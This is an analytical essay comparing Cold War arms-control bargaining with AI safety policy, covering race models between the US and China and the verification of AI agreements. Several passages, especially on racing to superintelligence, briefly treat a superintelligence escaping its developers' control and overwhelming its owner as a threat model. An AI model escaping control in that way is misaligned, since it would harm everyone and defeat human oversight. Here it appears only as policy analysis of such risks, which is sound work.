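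The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs whatever Nixon did. The CIA detected the first signs of a Soviet programme in 1969. Soviet negotiators never raised a MIRV ban in the first talks, and their later proposal would have left them free to test. But they wanted strict limits on missile defences, which would have removed a main justification for MIRVs. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze, because Nixon forbade him to propose it. A ban seems less likely than Smith hoped, but Nixon would have lost very little by letting him ask.

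### The Safeguard anti-missile system

Safeguard was a much better bargaining chip because the administration was willing to limit it. Nixon announced it in March 1969 as a network of 12 sites that would shoot down incoming missiles, mainly to protect American missile silos. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against a Senate amendment to stop it. When the Senate debated the system again in 1970, the administration argued that it needed something to trade with the Soviet Union, and Safeguard survived.

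Smith and Kissinger's scientific advisers favoured a complete ban on missile defences, but this was held back. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 instead allowed each country up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one protecting its capital and the other a missile field. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each.

Supporters of the theory can point out that the Soviet Union refused to negotiate limits on missile defences in 1967 but signed a treaty limiting them in 1972, after the United States had funded both MIRVs and Safeguard. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) cites Soviet statements of concern about Safeguard in the first round of talks. Until April 1971, the Soviet ambassador insisted on settling missile defences before discussing offensive missiles. He then dropped that demand, so Safeguard may have helped the United States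 get the limits on Soviet launchers in the Interim Agreement.

The timing of the talks makes it less likely that Safeguard was needed to limit missile defences. In April 1970 the United States offered to restrict each side to defending its capital, and the Soviet Union quickly agreed. Nixon and Kissinger had probably expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird worried that news of the acceptance would leak and damage the case for Safeguard. But in March 1971 the administration proposed four sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union, and over the following months it reduced its own share to three and then two. The 1972 treaty allowed two sites each, so it limited missile defences less strictly than the deal the Soviet Union had accepted in 1970.

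Safeguard had also begun to determine what the United States proposed. Nixon told his Secretary of State in March 1971 that he wanted the negotiating position to match his budget requests. That August, Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles. He kept seeking them because the administration had already asked Congress for them and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow. His staff had estimated that four sites would save only about ten American missiles from the worst attack they considered plausible for 1979.

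The campaign for Safeguard also distorted intelligence, according to History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA*. The White House wanted Congress to believe that the largest Soviet missile already had MIRVs. CIA director Richard Helms spent much of 1969 explaining that it did not, until the White House pressed him to soften his agency's estimates. A government that needs support for a bargaining chip has an incentive to exaggerate what its rival can do.

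Woolf offers the most persuasive alternative explanation of the treaty: the Soviet Union had its own doubts about the cost and effectiveness of missile defences. CIA findings support her. In August 1970 the agency's analysts reported that the Soviets had significantly scaled back their own system, probably because they realised that a determined attack could defeat it. Cooper objects that Gorbachev's reforms can't explain a treaty signed in 1972, but Woolf's explanation of this treaty doesn't rely on them.

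Safeguard probably gave the United States some leverage over Soviet offensive missiles and little over missile defences. This is hard to confirm because the administration did not try to get the limits without it. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, notes a further drawback of this kind of bargaining. To win Senate support for several arms agreements, including the 1972 accords, administrations argued that the agreements required full funding of new nuclear weapons.

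### Kennedy's pause in nuclear tests

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He had not asked the Soviet Union for anything first. Within weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a test-ban treaty that left out underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

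Kennedy's step seems to have followed Osgood's method. It was public, limited and easy to reverse, and other countries could detect a violation from the radioactive fallout. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and attributes his initiative to a belief that mistrust was keeping the two sides from pursuing their common interests.

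But the pause itself probably did not persuade Khrushchev to negotiate. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the public was worried about fallout. The United States and Britain had already proposed a treaty in August 1962 that would have allowed underground tests. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so Kennedy gave up little. His promise may have made the talks easier, and Osgood would not have expected much more from a first step.

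Khrushchev may also have had a motive unrelated to the United States, which was to put pressure on China not to develop its own bomb. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China at the time, and the treaty, which China opposed, deepened the split. American officials welcomed that. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* argues that states can use arms agreements to divide their adversaries.

In an earlier pause, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a very large series of explosions. By then France had tested its first bomb and the United States had declared itself free to resume, so the Soviet Union was not breaking a binding promise. Still, the informal pause lasted less than three years, while no party to the 1963 treaty has openly resumed atmospheric testing.

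The 1963 treaty deferred a ban on underground tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev had offered three, but they never agreed on a number. The two countries continued to test underground until the early 1990s, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. Negotiators completed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force.

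There is little sign that Kennedy could have got Khrushchev to accept more inspections by holding back the atmospheric pause as a bargaining chip, since Khrushchev had already refused a higher number when both countries were free to test anywhere. By accepting the smaller agreement, Kennedy ended almost all the fallout from American and Soviet tests. He also removed some of the public pressure for a complete ban, because underground tests were much easier for people to ignore.

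### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, while refusing to halt MIRV tests, Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the American stockpile destroyed and limited the programme to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

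Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. It dropped this condition in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

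The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

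This case is weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears. The United States gave up a weapon and the Soviet Union cheated for some twenty years, but the American renunciation did not cause the Soviet programme, which had existed for decades. Keeping an American arsenal might not have ended it either. Soviet scientists who defected said that many of their colleagues assumed the United States was cheating too, so an open American programme would have confirmed their reasons for continuing.

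Nixon also probably could not have traded the weapons for inspections. The Soviet Union was refusing intrusive inspection of its nuclear forces in the same years, although it had much more to gain there. Nixon could have destroyed the American weapons and still refused to sign a treaty without better ways to verify compliance. That would have avoided some false confidence, but it would also have given up the legal ban that other countries joined.

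Nixon probably moved early because he did not think he was giving up much. His advisers regarded biological weapons as slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The case shows that a government need not wait for a rival when a measure is in its own interest anyway, but it doesn't show that a state can safely give up something valuable before its rival does.

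### Limits of the comparison

These are only four cases, and they are not independent. The MIRV and Safeguard decisions were part of the same negotiation, Nixon and Kissinger were involved in three of the four cases, and all four concern the same two rivals. The Cold War examples in which bargaining chips look most successful also come from a period when the Soviet leadership and economy were changing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any weapon.

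Hindsight also affects which cases get studied. Historians have written a great deal about MIRVs partly because Kissinger came to regret them. A president who held back a concession, lost nothing by it and never had to explain himself would attract much less attention. And, as Woolf points out about Safeguard, no one can rerun the talks with a different American policy.

Arms-control measures and AI safety measures also differ in whom they protect. A missile is meant to threaten the rival, so cancelling it mainly makes the rival safer, and it makes some sense to ask for something in return. But a government that withholds pre-release testing of AI models as a bargaining chip bears part of the risk itself while it waits for an offer.

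The weapons in the nuclear cases were also easier to count than software. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and instruments around the world could detect an atmospheric explosion. Even so, the difficulty of counting the warheads inside a missile was enough to prevent a simple agreement. Biological weapons are the closest of the four to AI, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon and a small team can work out of sight. AI models are even harder to count because a developer can copy one in hours, and the same model can help with medical research or a cyberattack. The chips that train the largest models are more like missiles in that they are physical objects.

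## How do the stakes change the argument?

A government cannot decide whether to adopt or defer a safety measure from the size of the stakes alone. Advocates of racing stress how much their country would lose if a rival built superintelligence first, and their critics answer that a disaster with such a system would harm the winner too. Either loss could be enormous, so the decision depends partly on how much the particular measure changes the chance of each. Over a wide range of values, the best choice also depends on what the government expects its rival to do.

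### If the rival wins

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Dario Amodei, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all important tasks.

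Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe what the loser might face. A state might gain a weapon that subdues its rivals without touching their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would be worse, because AI would locate a rival's submarines and missile launchers and the rival could not retaliate. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

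If defeat by a rival would be bad enough, even a small increase in its probability could outweigh a large gain in safety. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they illustrate this reasoning with an example. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, building is the less dangerous choice. Holding back becomes less dangerous if an agreement can reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent.

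The argument is much weaker when officials apply it to an ordinary safety rule. The harm from losing a race to superintelligence counts against the voluntary tests that Trump put off in May 2026 only if the tests make losing more likely. If defeat would cause 1,000 units of harm and a measure raised its probability by two percentage points, the added expected harm would be 20 units. Even two points may be too high an estimate for pre-release testing, which takes little away from the present lead if training continues during the tests.

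The advantage also may not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman point out that capabilities would have to jump too quickly for rivals to keep up, and that the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

### If a disaster strikes the winner too

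Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and conclude that this makes racing extremely dangerous. A system able to overwhelm a great power's military could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control. The quick jump in capabilities that makes the advantage decisive would also leave developers very little time to work out how to control the system.

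Rivals would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A racing state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win, in which case its own victory would be in doubt. Even a successful American project could harm American democracy, because the few people controlling the system would have overwhelming power at home.

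These dangers follow from the assumption that AI would give a decisive advantage. Someone who instead expects AI to spread gradually through many countries has less reason to fear a race, but also less reason to enter one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

Supporters of racing can reply that the rival will build the system anyway, so holding back doesn't remove the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises this view as "if we don't build it, then they will" before disputing it. The United States pursued the first atomic bomb partly out of a similar fear, that Nazi Germany would get there first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some concern remained until the Trinity test in July 1945, two months after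 Germany had surrendered. A race can therefore keep a risky project going after the original rival has dropped out.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that losing the race and losing control could both be catastrophic. They expect states to respond by threatening to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, through means ranging from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

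Katzke and Futerman see the same incentive to attack as a path to war. Their pessimism about deterring a determined rival has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. MAIM also helps little with everyday safety measures. A government might attack a data centre to prevent a rival from dominating the world, but it would be unlikely to attack one because the rival had skipped an audit.

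### An example with two states

A simple example helps to compare the danger of falling behind with the danger of a disaster. Two states each choose whether to adopt or defer the same safety measure. If they make the same choice, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one defers, it gets 10 and the other gets −L, where L is the expected harm of falling behind. Each deferral also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which each state would lose D.

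With L at 20, and before counting the disaster, the payoffs are as follows. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B adopts | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 5, 5 | −20, 10 |
| **A defers** | 10, −20 | 5, 5 |

Each state does better by deferring, whatever the other does. If D is 100, each deferral lowers both states' expected payoffs by 10, which changes the payoffs in the table.

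| | B adopts | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 5, 5 | −30, 0 |
| **A defers** | 0, −30 | −15, −15 |

State A now prefers to adopt if B adopts, because 5 is better than 0. But if B defers, A prefers to defer too, because −15 is better than −30. This is an assurance game, so without trust the two states could end up in the bottom-right cell, although both prefer the top-left one.

More generally, a state whose rival adopts gets 5 by adopting and 10 − 0.1D by deferring, so adopting is better if D is above 50. A state whose rival defers gets −L − 0.1D by adopting and 5 − 0.2D by deferring, so adopting is better if D is above 50 + 10L. If L is 0, both thresholds are 50, and each state does better to defer below that and adopt above it, whatever its rival does. If L is 20, the second threshold rises to 250. When D is between 50 and 250, each state does better by matching its rival, so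 its choice depends on how sure it is that the rival will adopt.

These payoffs also determine how much assurance a state needs. Adopting is the better bet if the probability that the rival adopts is greater than 1 − (0.1D − 5)/L. With L at 20 and D at 100, the threshold is 75 per cent. Doubling D to 200 lowers it to 25 per cent, while doubling L to 40 with D still at 100 raises it to almost 88 per cent. Both sides in the debate are therefore right about which way their stakes push the decision.

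Trump's remarks about winning the race and about how good the technology is fit a high L and a low D, and someone who believes both will usually defer safety measures. A critic would need to convince Trump that the risk of disaster is larger than he thinks or that the particular measure would not make the United States lose the race.

Katzke and Futerman also describe an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. The numbers only illustrate an order of preference, so they don't measure how much trust the United States and China would need.

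A government can also try to lower the stakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that it can avoid strategic disaster however AI develops. If such preparations cut L from 20 to 4 while D stayed at 100, adopting would always be the better choice. But preparations that made a disaster less harmful would also lower D, and if D fell below 50, each state would defer again.

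### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, and many later models start from it. Each competitor chooses how careful to be, instead of choosing between adopting and deferring safety measures.

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. That team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability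 matters much more than cutting corners.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Since winning is worth *se* more than losing, it gains ε*se*/*μ*. In the cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

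*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
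| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely because they care more about beating each other. Adding teams usually does too, unless skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

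A more surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to get in front. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) complicates this finding. In its model, the race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. The United States and China can't be totally ignorant of who is ahead, because government testers and private researchers publish estimates of the gap between them.

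The version with public information supports part of Anthropic's case for a large lead. If the leading team is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead makes it more careful. But this happens only because the team in the model uses its whole lead for safety, which a real government may not do.

### When a rival is just behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. They gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or sometimes deploy a weaker but safer one. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Since *e* is less than 1, both prefer defeat to disaster.

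A state that is far behind tends to hold back because it has little chance of winning. A very hostile state that is close behind may gamble on a risky deployment, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. A policy of keeping China slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than a tie or a much larger lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in human participants, though they had far less at stake than governments do.

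Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle on a safer pattern in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and they use only a weaker version if they draw level. Reducing that chance from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 could therefore make a disaster more likely.

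This gives supporters of deferral a reason to doubt some safety work, but it is a poor objection to rules on release. The extra danger comes from states using a more powerful system because they think it has become safe enough. A rule that keeps the system off the market until it passes a test directly limits such use.

### Does a bigger disaster stop a race?

In the two-state example, a large enough D makes both states adopt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both have reason to speed up. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed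 up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels either racing or pacing can be, and at high levels only pacing is. These cases correspond to the three ranges of D in the example with L at 20. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm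 that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Unevenly matched states may respond differently to the same danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For some parameter values both pause, for others both race, and for others each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In another range, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Greater trust would not fix that last case, since the laggard races even when it knows the leader has paused.

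Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a larger potential disaster does not slow a race between states, contrary to the RAND model. Tan considers a race already under way, in which the second state to finish gets almost nothing and suffers fully from any disaster the first one causes. The harm from the disaster is then the same whether a state goes first or second, so it does not affect the decision. A larger disaster only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect a net loss.

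A small change to the two-state example produces a similar result. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent whether one state defers or both do. A state whose rival has deferred then gets −L − 0.2D by adopting and 5 − 0.2D by deferring. The 0.2D term is the same in both, so deferring is better however bad the disaster would be. Joint adoption can still be stable, but only while each state expects the other to adopt.

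Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that one state's precautions do not reduce the risk when the other takes none. Most of the measures that governments have deferred do reduce it, as when pre-release tests catch a flaw in a state's own model. The assumption fits better if the main danger comes from a single superintelligence and the rival is certain to build it first.

### What the results depend on

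*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, so the disaster hits them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, models a race in which the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety. In the two-state example, confining the risk to the state that defers would leave the thresholds at 50 and 250, because a state can't change the risk created by its rival's deferral. Sharing the risk does give each state a reason to want the other's models to be safe. The thresholds also require that a state suffers from the disaster it helps to cause. If the harm fell entirely on other countries, a state would always gain by deferring.

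The states in the example agree that each deferral adds 10 percentage points of risk. Suppose D is 100 and state B believes each deferral adds only 4 points. B then expects 6 from deferring alone, compared with 5 if both states adopt, so it defers whatever A does. If A realises this, it defers as well. So one sceptical government is enough to prevent joint adoption, even if the other is right about the danger.

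Real estimates of the danger vary widely. Roussel and colleagues justify their 15 per cent figure with surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, so about half or more saw a smaller chance. They also cite open letters and polls as signs of growing concern, but public concern is only indirect evidence of what a president or a party leader believes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which may make the risks harder to establish.

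The race is not only between two unified actors, because companies build most frontier models and also compete with others in their own country. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the extra danger they create. In an illustrative scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. A shared limit on the computing power they put into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less.

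Those figures come from assumptions, not measurements of real labs, and Gan's scenario leaves out foreign competitors that ignore the rule. But the scenario does show that when a government defers a domestic rule because of a foreign rival, it also leaves its own companies racing one another. Gan argues that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow that race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

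A bigger possible disaster justifies a measure only to the extent that the measure makes the disaster less likely. If a measure cut the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the thresholds with L at 20 would rise from 50 and 250 to 500 and 2,500. With D at 100, each state would then do better to defer, whatever the other did. In Gan's scenario, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while leaving them free to race, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

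## How does verifiability change the argument?

A rival's promise is a weak reason to defer a safety measure if nobody can check whether the rival keeps it. The government that defers takes on the drawbacks of the delay immediately, while the benefit depends on conduct it can't see. Governments can already check some promises about AI fairly well, such as a promise not to build very large data centres, but they can barely check the two from the 2026 summits, on incidents and on military decisions. Some deferred measures, including ways to locate chips, would make later promises easier to check.

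### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a delay does a state 4 units of harm, and a rival's promise, if kept, brings it 10 units of benefit. The trade is worth making only if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to keep the promise.

That chance depends partly on what the rival expects to happen if it cheats. Let *G* be its gain from cheating undetected, *P* the penalty if the other side catches it, and *d* the probability of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

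*d* × *P* > (1 − *d*) × *G*,

or, rearranged, if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, *d* must exceed 20 per cent. Monitors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them if the penalty is heavy. If the penalty drops to 10, *d* must exceed 50 per cent.

No court imposes penalties on great powers. If a rival breaks a deal, the state that deferred a measure in exchange can still punish it by adopting the measure, but this threat is weaker if delay makes the measure less effective. For example, blacklisting a chip smuggler achieves less after most of the chips have left.

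The victim also has to act on the violations it detects. If the United States would detect a violation 40 per cent of the time but respond to only half of those it detected, the chance of a penalty would be 20 per cent, just short of what the example requires. A government that holds measures back to protect its talks gives others reason to doubt that it would respond, because it would have the same reason to overlook a violation. Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List for about a year while other officials asked for a listing, and a rival that expects similar delays has less reason to fear a penalty.

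Monitors must also detect cheating before the cheat's advantage becomes irreversible. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month, their chance of finding it within five months is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23 per cent, which is enough in the first example. If the project needs only three months to succeed, the chance falls to 14 per cent, which is not enough. If the victim needs time to prepare a response, monitors must find the project even sooner.

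*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this period changes while two countries pause frontier development. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. If the follower started two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

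After 18.9 months of pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter a secret advance would then cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a verified pause of five years.

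Gan's payoffs and growth rates are assumptions, so the exact dates are unreliable. The direction of the result is more believable, because a larger stock of idle chips makes a breakout quicker. The model also gives some support to Anthropic's case for negotiating from a large lead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

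### Why states refuse inspectors

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the risk created by what inspectors learn. They model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would save money by making one.

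Their condition for deterrence is a fuller version of the simple one above. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own intelligence can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the deal creates, *W* − *V* is how much better off the cheat is when newly armed than under punishment, *k* is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

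The condition assumes that everyone learns of a successful effort at once. This assumption fits a nuclear test better than AI, because developers can keep a powerful model in-house for months. If success stayed secret, the left side of the condition would be smaller and the watcher would need a higher τ.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides can always make a deal when inspections reveal no secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would see a breakout immediately and respond with the same delay as it would without a deal, so the deal leaves it no worse off. This seems to contradict Gan, but Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors as negligible. Their result also assumes that joining the deal doesn't slow the watcher's response, but a country that has paused its own developers might need time to restart them.

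Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

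States have found it easier to limit things that a rival can see without permission. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a ship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They reached no agreement on military aircraft, partly because a factory for civilian planes could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman also argue that better satellites explain why nuclear talks succeeded a few years after a similar American proposal for a freeze failed in 1964. A competing explanation for the failure is that the Soviet Union refused the freeze because it was far behind at the time.

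The 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe shows how states can sometimes verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled on much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

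An AI data centre has no such sensor yet, and it contains a lot that its owner wants to keep secret. An inspector who copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would have the product itself. The US government already accuses Chinese developers of extracting American know-how through ordinary customer accounts, so it is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Chinese officials are also distrustful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they naturally view any American proposal for limits as a trap.

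Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to believe the monitor was impartial and could keep secrets.

### What can outsiders check?

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check, because they need a lot of power and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by size, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column gives other researchers' estimates of how many known data centres draw at least as much power as a site of each size.

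| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Known data centres this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test on satellite images, a computer classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They rely on a single open-source analysis for the 10,000 figure, and intelligence agencies may do better.

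Whether that is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Four published proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. So satellites could help enforce a high limit but not a low one, and limits will have to fall as better algorithms achieve more with each chip.

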